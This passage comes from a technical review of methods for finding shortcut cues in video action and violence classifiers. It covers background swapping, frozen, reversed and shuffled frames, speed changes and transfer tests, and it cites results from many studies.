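*VQ-VAD* (2026) provides evidence that movement features can transfer. The detector receives only people's body movements, without any background, and learns what normal movement looks like. On the surveillance dataset NWPUC, it had an AUC of 0.615 after training on a dataset called CMU Panoptic and 0.617 after training on NWPUC itself, though neither score is good. On ShanghaiTech, training on CMU Panoptic instead of ShanghaiTech lowered the AUC from 0.806 to 0.751. Even a cue that is general enough to transfer well may not be the target concept.

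### Adding bands to the transfer test

Sorting the clips of both datasets into bands of equal movement helps to separate these cases. Take again the classifier that flags only clips with a lot of movement. If v is the share of violent clips with a lot of movement and a the share of acceptable ones, then

AUC = 0.5 + (v − a) / 2

With v = 80% and a = 20% in the training dataset, the AUC is 0.80. If the shares in a new dataset are 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.60. A different classifier, one that ignores movement, could show the same fall because the new clips are blurred. The overall scores are identical, but the scores within the bands are not:

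| Classifier and new dataset | Overall AUC, old and new | AUC within bands, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only movement, which is a weaker cue in the new dataset | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Ignores movement, and the new clips are blurred | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Uses only movement, which is an equally strong cue in the new dataset | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The last row describes the shared shortcut, which an ordinary transfer test misses. Grouping clips into bands by amount of movement cannot separate the effect of blur from that of a change in the definition of violence, since both lower the AUC within the bands. To separate them, annotators would have to relabel the new clips by the old dataset's rule. Training another network on part of the new dataset would also help, by showing how difficult the clips are for a network trained on that dataset. Ciampi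 and colleagues have published a split of Bus Violence that makes this possible.

Researchers should first convert the clips to a common frame rate and resolution so that measurements of movement are comparable across the two datasets. Each band of movement also needs both violent and acceptable clips. Bus Violence is a poor choice because its acceptable clips contain so little fast movement. AIRTLab is better because its acceptable clips include hugs, jumps and high fives.

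Haque and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on hockey footage and tested it on AIRTLab clips. By the published scores, it flagged all 35 violent test clips and 14 of the 18 acceptable ones, which looks like a movement shortcut triggered by hugs and high fives. A second hockey-trained network, built on the similar image model VGG19, also flagged 14 of the 18 acceptable clips but caught only 26 of the 35 violent ones. It flagged acceptable clips about as often as violent ones, so it may have been responding to the room or the cameras. Comparing the second network's false alarms on fast and slow acceptable clips would help to decide between these explanations. Eighteen clips are too few for that, but a network trained only on hockey can be tested on all 120 acceptable clips in AIRTLab.

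## Tests that replace the background, the person or the colour

If a network flags hugs because of the room they take place in, a controlled edit that puts the same hug in a different room should change the score. A trained network normally gives the same clip the same score, so if two versions of a clip differ in only one respect and get different scores, that difference must be the cause. By contrast, bands of equal movement and transfer tests compare different clips, which may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

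An edit changes more than intended. Pasting a person into another video creates visible edges and mismatched lighting, and can make feet slide across the floor. To attribute a change in score to the new background, testers therefore need a control, such as an edit that has the same flaws but keeps the original kind of background.

### Pasting people onto other backgrounds

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, built a toolkit called HAT that edits clips automatically. Its Action Swap test works as follows:

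1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to a person in each frame of a clip, for example someone eating ice cream.
2. The program picks a different action at random, for example playing basketball, and a clip that shows it.
3. An inpainting network removes the people from the basketball clip and fills the gaps with plausible background.
4. The program pastes the person eating ice cream onto the empty basketball court, frame by frame.

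The edited clip has one label for the person's action and another for the background's, which gives two measures:

person accuracy = clips classified as the person's action / all swapped clips

background error = clips classified as the background's action / all swapped clips

The researchers made three swaps of each of the 5,631 Kinetics-400 validation clips in which people cover between 5% and 50% of every frame. Across 74 trained networks, person accuracy averaged 16.8% and background error averaged 29.5%, and background error was the higher of the two in every network. About 54% of predictions matched neither label, so the new background's label does not explain many of the errors.

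HAT can also choose backgrounds by how similar the settings of two actions usually are. These are the results for one SlowFast network:

| Source of the new background | Person accuracy | Background error |
|---|---|---|
| Another clip of the same action | 69.6% | – |
| One of the 5 actions with the most similar settings | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Any other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| One of the 200 actions with the least similar settings | 15.4% | 40.0% |

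In HAT, the background includes the objects people are using. When it removes someone drinking coffee, for example, the mug stays in the video. Some of the background error may therefore come from objects, which agrees with the finding by Shvetsova and colleagues that much of Kinetics-400 can be classified from lists of objects.

HAT also produces clips with the people removed and clips with only the people, against a plain colour. Networks kept about 70% of their accuracy without the people and about 30% without the background. Chung and colleagues conclude that around 70% of the accuracy comes from outside the people. But the two percentages are not shares of a total, because a network that could recognise every action from either the person or the setting alone would keep 100% in both tests.

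### Whether the seams cause the errors

Ordinary training videos don't contain cut-out figures, so the seams alone might make the networks fail. The first row of the table controls for this with clips that also have seams. The SlowFast network still classified 69.6% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% of ordinary clips from the full validation set.

The control is incomplete, because the background in those clips also indicates the right action. The same network reached 56.1% with the people removed, so it could do fairly well on the control clips even if the seams made the pasted person unrecognisable.

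The background errors are harder to explain by seams around the pasted figure. Errors caused by bad pasting could fall on any of 399 wrong actions, so they would be unlikely to match the background's action about 30% of the time unless the network was using the background.

Another way to answer the objection is to find unedited videos in which the action and the setting don't match. Weinzaepfel and Rogez did this in *Mimetics* (2019), a collection of 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as brushing their teeth or playing the violin. They checked that a human observer could recognise each action. They had to search for the clips by hand, because the image classifiers used in building Kinetics failed on mimed actions.

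Chung and colleagues found that networks with higher person accuracy on swapped clips also tended to do better on Mimetics. This supports using swaps to rank networks, though the exact percentages could still depend on the editing. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) points out that Mimetics doesn't control how much helpful context each clip contains, and that vision-language models may have trained on the same YouTube videos. The paper introduces MIME, a benchmark in which researchers can adjust the context precisely.

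### Larger models, more frames and different prompts

Zhou and colleagues used HAT's random swaps to compare older networks with vision-language models. With all 400 Kinetics actions as possible answers, Slow-Only, a version of SlowFast without the branch for fast movement, had a person accuracy of 11.71% and a background error of 26.24%. The figures were 4.32% and 15.07% for CLIP, which matches images with text, and 4.06% and 20.01% for SigLIP2, a similar model. These two models received only the middle frame of each clip.

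CLIP's average combines very different results for different backgrounds. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP chose that action for 89% of clips. The figure was 75% for "decorating the christmas tree" and zero for "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet". Zhou and colleagues explain that a background misleads a model most when it is distinctive and consistently accompanies one action. If the same is true for violence classifiers, a boxing ring should mislead them more than an ordinary street would.

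Zhou and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version with five possible answers: the person's action, the background's action and three unrelated ones. Random guessing would pick each answer 20% of the time. The table also includes accuracy on Mimetics, again with five choices.

| Model, five-choice test | Mimetics | Person accuracy | Background error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 57.64% | 35.81% | 55.41% |
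| CLIP | 46.84% | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP2 | 48.95% | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.83% | 40.29% | 48.84% |
| InternVL3-78B | 66.61% | 45.73% | 48.39% |

These figures are not comparable with the all-class ones. Slow-Only's person accuracy tripled simply because there were fewer answers to choose from.

InternVL3 is a family of vision-language models, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The larger model recognised the person's action more often than the smaller one, but it chose the action suggested by the background almost as often. Nearly all of its gain in person accuracy came from choosing one of the three unrelated answers less often, for 5.9% of clips compared with 10.9%.

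Giving InternVL3 more frames raised its person accuracy and lowered its background error. This supports the earlier suggestion that sparse sampling makes a moderation system more dependent on the setting. HAT's results show the same tendency, but the effect is tiny. TSN networks trained on eight, five and three frames kept 67.9%, 68.3% and 69.4% of their accuracy after HAT removed the people.

The wording of the question also made some difference. With a neutral question, GPT-4o mini had a person accuracy of 39.14% and a background error of 51.40%. Instructions to consider only the person and ignore the background raised the accuracy to 40.92% and lowered the error to 46.99%. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, revising them in response to the scores. The best one, which included an instruction to ignore where the video takes place, gave an accuracy of 46.70% and an error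 of 41.55%.

Instructing the model instead to judge by the background alone raised the background error only to 52.95%. Either the model mostly failed to follow this instruction, or its answers to the neutral question already depended on the background about as much as they could. These results suggest that adding "judge only what the people do" to a written moderation policy would reduce the problem but not remove it.

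### Frozen clips and the person's appearance

A person pasted onto a new background still carries static cues, such as clothes, equipment and posture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built SCUBA and SCUFO to separate these cues from the background. SCUBA shows the moving person in front of a still image (a photograph of a place, a computer-generated picture or a pattern of stripes). SCUFO repeats a single frame of a SCUBA clip, so nothing moves. A network that uses movement to recognise actions should do well on SCUBA and badly on SCUFO.

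Contrasted accuracy is the share of clips that a network gets right in the SCUBA version and wrong in the frozen one. In the conflict test, the researchers add a motionless person from another video to a SCUBA clip with a striped background and count only the moving person's action as correct.

The table shows results on HMDB51 for Swin-T, a small video transformer, after different kinds of training.

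| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflict test | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 39.6% | 29.7% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 47.4% | 40.3% |
| ALBAR, adversarial loss only | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 42.3% |
| ALBAR, complete | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 48.1% | 53.2% |

With standard training, the network recognised a fifth of the actions from one frozen frame on an unrelated background, compared with 2% for guessing. FAME, which trains networks on clips with exchanged backgrounds, raised accuracy on SCUBA by 7.5 points. It also raised accuracy on the frozen clips by 6.5 points, so part of its gain on SCUBA seems to come from greater reliance on the person's appearance. Accuracy on ordinary clips hardly changed, so it did not reveal this reliance.

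Li and colleagues designed StillMix to suppress both kinds of static cue. It blends still frames that strongly suggest some action into training clips but keeps the clips' original labels, so the still frames become unreliable evidence for the label.

Fioresi and colleagues designed ALBAR with the same aim. During training, the network receives each clip and a frozen version made from one of its frames. An adversarial loss rewards the network for recognising the action in the moving clip and penalises it for doing so in the frozen one. With this loss alone, the network learned to give confident wrong answers for frozen clips, so the researchers added a loss that favours equal probabilities for all actions in those clips and another that makes the output less sensitive to small changes in them.

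Fioresi and colleagues emphasise the rise in contrasted accuracy from 27.8% to 53.2%. This measure favours ALBAR, because ALBAR trains on frozen clips much like those in SCUFO. A network could learn to avoid the right answer on frozen clips and still rely on clothes and equipment in moving ones. This is a real possibility, because the version with only the adversarial loss raised contrasted accuracy to 42.3% but did worse than the standard network on both SCUBA and the conflict test. The complete method's gains of about 10 points on SCUBA and 12 on the conflict test are better evidence that it reduced reliance on static cues.

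SCUBA also shows how a flaw in the editing can create a new shortcut. Fioresi and colleagues found that its UCF-101 version cut people out with rectangles, which left snow around a skier. They made a new version with tight outlines. A Swin-T network with standard training scored 42.3% on the old version, and a separately trained one scored 18.8% on the new one. The tight outlines also removed equipment, which may explain some of the difference.

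Li and colleagues showed a sample of the edited clips to paid workers to check that the actions were still recognisable. At least two of three workers confirmed the action in 96% of the UCF-101 clips, 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 85% of the Kinetics-400 clips, so the editing usually preserved the action. These percentages are not comparable with the networks' percentages, because the workers only had to say whether a clip matched a given label, while the networks had the harder task of choosing among up to 400 labels.

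The evidence that ALBAR helps with harmful footage is limited. Fioresi and colleagues used features from an ALBAR-trained network in a detector for UCF-Crime, and the detector's AUC rose from 0.824 to 0.849. It could have improved because it relied less on places and cameras, but they did not test it on crime footage with new backgrounds.

### Training networks to ignore the setting

Another test is to remove the background from the training clips. When Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on clips showing only the people, its background error on swapped clips fell from 23.42% to 2.09%. With 50 action classes, guessing would give 2%, so the background evidently no longer had any effect. Accuracy on ordinary clips also fell, from 49.93% to 23.46%.

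Person accuracy on swapped clips rose from 9.62% with the ordinary network to 23.34% with this one, which scored almost the same on ordinary clips. The cut-out figures therefore contain enough information to recognise about 23% of the actions, so damage to the figures cannot fully explain the ordinary network's lower score.

A milder change kept the ordinary training clips and added an equal number with the people pasted onto unrelated photographs of places. This lowered Slow-Only's background error to 14.41%, while its accuracy on ordinary clips fell only to 46.56%. Some of the improvement could come from training on clips with visible seams around the pasted people, because the test clips have them too. But accuracy on Mimetics, which has no seams, also rose, from 6.87% to 10.24%.

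Choi and colleagues tried to remove scene information from a network's internal features by adding two losses. For the scene-adversarial loss, a small classifier learns to identify the type of place from the features, while the main network learns to prevent this. For the other loss, the researchers cover the people in a clip with a plain colour and train the network to give every action equal probability, reasoning that it shouldn't be able to name an action when nobody is visible.

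The small classifier's accuracy at identifying places fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing would score 0.3%. When adapted to other datasets, the network was more accurate than one given standard training, scoring 56.7% rather than 53.6% on HMDB51, 84.5% rather than 83.5% on UCF-101, and 20.5% rather than 18.0% on Diving48.

The relative gain was smallest on UCF-101, where scene features alone classify about 60% of clips correctly, and largest on Diving48, where they are nearly useless. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.90 between scene bias and relative gain. One would expect this pattern if the standard network had relied on scenes. However, the correlation is based on seven data points, six of which come from different splits of two datasets.

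### Rendered people and changes of colour

Rendering clips with computer graphics avoids seams. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* introduces Ctrl-A-Bias, a set of 8,400 rendered clips of a single person. It contains every combination of 20 actions, 10 motions per action, 7 skin textures, 2 camera positions and 3 outdoor backgrounds. The person's movement is identical in every version of a motion, which would be impossible with real actors.

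One background, an autumn park, biased models towards a few answers, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. Moving the camera from about six metres to about one metre away lowered accuracy for full-body actions such as cartwheels, because the limbs left the frame, but raised it for drinking and crying. A moderation classifier could likewise appear to depend on the setting when it actually depends on how much of the person is visible.

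To test for reliance on skin colour, the researchers compared predictions for each pair of skin textures:

divergence rate = motions with different predictions for the two textures / all motions

They chose the background and camera position that worked best for each action, which left 200 motions. All three models they tested changed some predictions. One model labelled a cartwheel correctly when the person had light skin but called it capoeira when the person had dark skin. TC-CLIP, the most accurate model, changed its predictions most often.

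The researchers then tested whether swapping some pairs of skin textures changed predictions significantly more often than swapping others. Several pairs did, but nearly all of these differences disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. Skin colour could still have an effect, because a model could be equally sensitive to every change of texture. However, a changed prediction may not reflect an association with skin colour, since a small change in brightness can tip a model between two nearly tied answers. Changing the colour of the person's shirt by a similar amount would be a useful control.

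Rendered video may be as unfamiliar to a network as a seam. The researchers first tested whether five models could recognise the rendered actions, and dropped two that did little better than chance. This makes the results for the other three more meaningful, although a model that recognises rendered clips may still classify them with less confidence than real ones.

Ctrl-A-Bias changes only skin colour, but a similar test could show whether a violence classifier relies on red as a sign of blood. The simplest version converts clips to greyscale. If the conversion preserves brightness, motion energy stays the same, so a change in score cannot come from the amount of movement. Greyscale video may itself be unfamiliar to the classifier, so a more specific test would turn only the blood green and, as a control, recolour an equally large patch of clothing. Turning ketchup or a red shirt green in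 harmless clips would show whether red objects raise those clips' scores.

### A fight in a living room and a hug in a boxing ring

The same approach could test a violence classifier by combining two actions with two settings. Suppose that a classifier gives these average scores, and flags anything above 0.6:

| | Boxing ring | Living room |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Hug | 0.70 | 0.10 |

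The average effect of each change is

effect of the action = [(0.95 − 0.70) + (0.55 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.35

effect of the setting = [(0.95 − 0.55) + (0.70 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.50

This classifier responds to fighting but more strongly to the boxing ring, so it flags the hug in the ring and misses the fight in the living room. A researcher who tested only the two unedited combinations, fights in rings and hugs in living rooms, would have found no errors.

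All four groups should consist of pasted clips. The fight in a boxing ring should be a fight moved from one ring to another, and the hug in a living room should be a hug moved from one living room to another. Every group then has seams, so seams alone cannot explain the differences between groups. Using many people, rings and rooms would prevent one odd clip from skewing the result.

Chung and colleagues have published HAT's code, which works with other recognition networks, but using it to test violence classifiers would require several changes. HAT would treat a knife as background, so the segmentation would have to keep weapons with the people holding them. It also excludes clips in which people cover less than 5% of the picture, which could rule out a lot of surveillance footage. Replacing a moving background with a still image, as in SCUBA, removes some of the clip's motion. A classifier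 that relies on movement would then give the edited clip a lower score, and testers would wrongly attribute the drop to the change of setting. Using footage from fixed cameras for both the people and the backgrounds would reduce this problem.

HAT's two measures are also less informative with only two labels. When a network chooses among 400 actions, picking the background's action is strong evidence that it used the background. If the only labels are "violent" and "acceptable", every error on a mismatched clip matches the background's label, even if the network missed the fight because of poor image quality. Comparing the network's scores for the same fight in different settings avoids this problem.

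The correct label can also change with the setting. Many platforms allow boxing, so punches that break the rules in a living room may be acceptable in a ring. Annotators would have to judge the edited clips by the platform's rule, without knowing the original labels. The hug is a simpler test because it should be acceptable in both places.

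## Tests that freeze, reverse, shuffle or speed up a clip

Freezing, reversing, shuffling or speeding up a clip tests whether a classifier's score depends on a single frame, the amount of movement, or the order of events. Unlike background replacement, which tests whether the classifier relies on the setting, these edits don't require cutting out or pasting parts of the image, so they leave no seams.

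### What each edit keeps and destroys

Freezing repeats one frame throughout the clip. It keeps the people, objects and setting in that frame, but removes all movement and anything visible only in other frames. Reversing keeps every frame next to the same neighbours but changes the direction of movement, so someone who sits down appears to stand up. Shuffling keeps every frame but separates the neighbours, which destroys the action. Dropping every second frame speeds up the clip. Events stay in order, but things move about twice as far from one frame to the next.

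A small example shows how these edits affect motion energy. A bar three pixels wide moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 over five frames. A one-pixel move changes two pixels, because the bar uncovers one behind it and covers one in front. A two-pixel move changes four, and a move of three or more changes six, because the old and new positions no longer overlap.

| Version | Positions of the bar | Pixels changed, pair by pair | Average |
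|---|---|---|---|
| As filmed | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Shuffled | 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 5 |
| Frozen | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every second frame dropped | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |

Shuffling multiplies the motion energy by two and a half, even though the bar no longer moves steadily to the right. The next table covers four kinds of classifier, each given the same five versions. The single-frame classifier scores only the middle frame, and the order-blind one takes the maximum or mean of all the frame scores.

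| Classifier | Frozen | Reversed | Shuffled | Every second frame dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Same | Same | Score of whichever frame is now in the middle | Same |
| Order-blind | Score of the frozen frame | Same | Same | Maximum stays or falls, mean may shift |
| Motion-energy | Falls to its minimum | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Order-aware | Usually falls | Changes if the action looks different backwards | Usually falls | Changes little if the action is still recognisable |

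Shuffling a clip's frames can distinguish a classifier that ignores frame order from one that measures motion energy, but reversing them cannot. A higher score after shuffling suggests that the classifier measures motion energy, while an unchanged score suggests that it ignores frame order.

A rise could also occur because a shuffled clip resembles a rapidly cut montage, and a network trained on action films might associate fast cutting with fights. Comparing two shuffles of the same clip would help distinguish these causes. The order 0, 2, 4, 3, 1 changes only 3.5 pixels per pair, so a classifier that relies on motion energy should score it below the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2.

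### Why reordering cannot change a maximum or a mean

Let s₁, …, s_N be the scores of a clip's frames, and let π be any reordering of them. Then

max(s_π(1), …, s_π(N)) = max(s₁, …, s_N)

(s_π(1) + … + s_π(N)) / N = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Both sides of the first line are the maximum of the same N numbers, and both sides of the second are the sum of the same N numbers. This assumes that each score depends on only one frame and the system scores the same frames before and after the edit.

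The second assumption fails when a system samples frames. Suppose a system scores frames 1, 31, 61 and so on up to 271 of a 300-frame clip. It will miss a punch that is visible only in frames 140 to 149. Shuffling the whole clip first makes the ten sampled frames a random selection, with a 29% chance of including the punch, so the score can change even though the classifier is order-blind. Reversing the clip also changes the selection, to frames 300, 270 and so on down to 30.

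Testers can rearrange the frames after sampling, as Rahman (2026) does in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*. They should then pass the frames straight to the classifier instead of saving a new video file. Video compression usually stores differences between neighbouring frames, so compressing a shuffled clip damages individual frames differently from compressing the original.

### Single-frame tests

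The obvious single-frame test is to repeat one frame and measure how far accuracy falls. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) did this in *What Makes a Video a Video* with C3D, which processes 16 frames at a time. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF-101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics.

These drops do not show how much C3D relied on movement. It had trained on moving video, so a frozen clip was unfamiliar, and the repeated frame may have been a poor one. The researchers corrected for both problems without retraining C3D:

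1. A second network turned the single frame into a 16-frame clip with invented movement. It had learned to do this without any action labels, by producing clips that caused the same responses inside C3D as real footage.
2. The researchers tried different frames from each clip and kept the one that made C3D most confident. This choice does not depend on the order of the frames.

The gap shrank to 6 points on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics. It was less than one point in about 40% of UCF-101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes. C3D still needed real movement to recognise push-ups and ball juggling, but not to recognise dog walking.

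About three quarters of the original drop on UCF-101 therefore came from the test method. But the corrected gap may be too small, because choosing the most confident of several attempts could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to movement. A low score on a frozen clip of a fight, or on SCUFO's frozen clips, is similarly ambiguous.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, also found that the choice of frame matters. Their probe uses the image model CLIP to convert up to 16 frames into lists of numbers. A small network then selects one frame without information about the frames' order, and the probe answers a question about the video from that frame alone. On the multiple-choice test MSR-VTT-MC, the probe scored 93.2%, the best earlier video model in the comparison scored 92.1%, and CLIP with a single frame and no selection scored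 84.8%.

On NExT-QA, which includes questions about causes and the order of events, the probe scored 49.2% and HGA, a model with motion features, scored 49.7%. The researchers then used the confidence and agreement of several probes to select the questions that seemed to need more than one frame. On those, the probe scored 20.2%, no better than guessing, and HGA scored 44.1%. The probe's score is low largely because of how the questions were selected. But HGA's score shows that it used information the probe lacked, which was not apparent from the near tie on the full dataset.

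A moderation system that scores a clip by its highest-scoring frame resembles this probe, since it also picks one frame and ignores frame order. It could match a clip-level network on an ordinary test set and still do much worse on the few clips that can't be classified from a single frame.

### Reversed and shuffled actions

Modi, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Video Action Detection*, tested action detectors, which must locate each person and name the action. In one test they froze each clip at its centre frame, and in another they reversed the clip. The table shows how often the detectors named the right action.

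| Dataset | As filmed | Frozen | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101-24 (24 classes from UCF-101) | 93.4% | 81.2% | 92.2% |
| JHMDB-21 (short clips, 21 classes) | 38.8% | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| AVA (films, 80 classes) | 21.2% | 7.7% | 20.8% |

On UCF101-24, a single frame was enough to identify most actions. On AVA, freezing the clips cut accuracy by nearly two thirds. Accuracy fell almost to zero for walking, driving and swimming but changed little for sitting, lying and standing. Modi and colleagues also tested their own surveillance dataset, MAMA, but accuracy there was only 9.2% on unedited clips, so the small changes are hard to interpret.

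Reversing the clips lowered label accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but this does not show that the detectors ignore order. A reversed clip of someone cycling is still recognisable as cycling, so the correct label stays the same. The UCF101-24 detector did respond to order. Its frame mAP, which measures whether it finds the right action in the right place in each frame, fell from 74.0% to 65.5% on reversed clips. Label accuracy alone would not have shown this drop, which is a reason to compare a harm classifier's scores as well as its decisions.

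*Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) tested which actions people need to see in the right order to recognise. The study shuffled the frames of each clip because showing only one frame would have removed most of the images as well as their order. Viewers tend to see false movement in shuffled video, so the frames appeared alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, with the other half black. For each clip, viewers chose from 5 to 15 similar actions.

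An action qualified as temporal if viewers usually recognised it in clips played in the normal order and shuffling lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics, or 60 for Something-Something. Actions that viewers often chose by mistake were also included. Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes qualified.

The 32 actions include drop kicks, high kicks, side kicks and wrestling. Viewers confused shuffled drop kicks with wrestling and high kicks, a mistake that would hardly matter for a violence classifier. The viewers chose only among similar actions, so the experiment does not show whether they could tell a shuffled kick from a dance step.

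Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then trained one network on the 50 temporal classes and another of the same type on 50 static classes. Shuffling the frames of the test clips hurt performance much more for the network trained on temporal classes. A network's sensitivity to frame order therefore depends on its training data as well as its design. A clip-level network trained on a violence dataset may learn to ignore order if joint speed or single frames are enough to separate the classes.

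### Video-language models

Models that answer questions about video show the same dependence on the test material. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, rearranged the frames for three models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | As filmed | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 81.47% | 79.80% | 79.80% |
| VideoMME, short videos | 72.33% | 71.00% | 69.56% |
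| TempCompass | 73.88% | 57.15% | 65.21% |
| TVBench | 54.69% | 33.66% | 42.34% |

Frame order seems to have almost no effect on the model's accuracy on the first two benchmarks, but a strong effect on the other two. On the latter two, reversing the clips lowers accuracy more than shuffling them, probably because a model that follows the reversed frames gives the opposite answer, which counts as wrong.

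Xue and colleagues also showed models a clip played forwards and backwards, in either order, and asked which part was reversed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and most other open models scored at chance because they gave the same answer every time. Order can evidently affect a model's answers even when the model can't report it, so asking a moderation model whether it considers order can't replace testing whether it does.

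*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL on an emotion dataset from 55.11% to 55.38%. The paper calls this definitive evidence that the model treats frames as an unordered collection. Rahman's results contradict that conclusion. They separate the benefit of having several frames from the benefit of having them in the right order, for the different types of question in TempCompass:

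| Question type | All frames instead of one: Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL | Right order instead of shuffled: Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute | +46 / +52 points | +37 / +37 points |
| Order of events | +29 / +21 | +33 / +30 |
| Direction | +17 / +19 | +14 / +12 |
| Speed | +11 / +11 | +5 / +1 |
| Action | +9 / +5 | +1 / +1 |

Qwen3-VL uses frame order when the question requires it, but order hardly helps it name an action, the task closest to harm classification. Models answered about half of the action questions correctly even from blank frames, compared with the 29% expected from guessing, so the wording of the answers must help a good deal.

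*TempCompass* (2024) includes questions about how fast an object or the whole video moves, or which of two objects is faster. Rahman concludes that these questions require several frames but not their order. The small change in accuracy does not rule out reliance on motion energy, because shuffling could make every clip seem faster, which would correct some answers and make others wrong. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) also warns that overall accuracy can hide opposite changes in individual answers.

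In that paper, the correct frame order gave no clear advantage in 38 of 41 comparisons. An untuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.1% with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% with no frames. These scores are based on 105 questions and are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so order could still help moderately. *What Happens When* (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks after shuffling.

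A model's accuracy may depend more on whether a brief event is visible than on the order of the frames. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. Removing the frames that showed the crucial event lowered it by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points, though on a smaller set of questions. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that InternVL3 relied less on the background when given more frames.

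Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle shuffled clips. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine models that rate the quality of generated video and compared their ranking on shuffled clips with their rankings on five published benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant.

Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 receive a numerical code for each frame's position. When Rahman reversed the frames but kept their original codes, Qwen3-VL tended to report the reversed event, while Molmo2 tended to report the event as filmed. When the codes matched the new order, Molmo2 reported the reversed event correctly. Rahman cautions that someone who rearranges frames inside the software without renumbering them could wrongly conclude that Molmo2 ignores frame order.

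### Speeding up a clip

A speed test is most useful for checking whether a classifier relies on fast movement. DIFEM, the violence detector of Mittal and colleagues, measures how far each joint moves between successive frames. Dropping every second frame roughly doubles that distance for steady movement, so a clip of people walking could get a score typical of a fight.

Speeding up a clip may also change its correct score, because a pat on the shoulder can look like a blow at double speed. A control that drops every second frame and halves the frame rate avoids this problem, since the event lasts as long as before and looks only slightly less smooth. If the classifier's score rises as much as it did for the faster clip, it is responding to how far things move between frames, regardless of how much time separates them. Platforms receive videos at many frame rates, so this error could affect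 ordinary uploads.

### When ignoring order is an error

None of the networks in these experiments was a harm classifier, and many violations are visible in a single frame. Nudity, a gun held to someone's head or a person tied to a chair remains recognisable whatever order the frames are in. Even a question about the order of events may be answerable without knowing the order of the frames. *Before It Fades* (2026) gives the example of a game in which objects become hidden. The question is about how the game ends, so the last frame is enough to answer it, and reversing the clip barely changes the model's response.

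Lower scores are ambiguous too, because they may drop simply because shuffled and frozen clips are unlike ordinary training data. Training a second network on shuffled clips would help. If it did as well on shuffled test clips as the original network does on normal ones, the dataset could be solved without frame order, though the original network might still use it.

The most informative clips are those whose correct label changes when they are played backwards. A clip of someone helping a person up from the floor, for example, may look in reverse like someone pushing them down. Rahman compares a model's answers on such clips with both the original label and the reversed one. For moderation, annotators would first have to confirm that the forward version is acceptable and the reversed version looks like an assault.

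When reversing a clip changes its correct label, a classifier that ignores frame order gives both versions the same score. At any threshold it gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. The same is true of a classifier that measures only motion energy. *TimeBlind* (2026) shows that a benchmark can be built to defeat such shortcuts. On its main measure, GPT-5 scored only 3.0% with shuffled frames and 4.5% with a single frame.

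Reversed video can also look unnatural, for example when hair or clothing moves against gravity. Testers should therefore reverse some clips whose label stays the same in reverse, such as hugs. If reversal raises the scores for hugs as much as for clips of people being helped up, the classifier is probably responding to the backward playback.

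## Explanation methods for finding shortcuts nobody suspected

Explanation methods can suggest shortcuts that nobody suspected, because they search the clip for whatever produced a trained classifier's output. Freezing a clip, reversing it or swapping its background only tests for a cue that someone has already thought of, and a transfer test can show that something is wrong without showing what. The best-documented cases involve classifiers of actions, emotions, sounds and text, not video moderation.

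### Generating a clip that changes the label

A counterfactual explanation is a version of a clip with the smallest realistic change that makes the classifier give a different label. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, produce such clips with Wan-I2V, a model that turns a picture into a video by removing noise step by step. For a given picture, the same starting noise always leads to the same video, so the program can search for a video by adjusting the noise:

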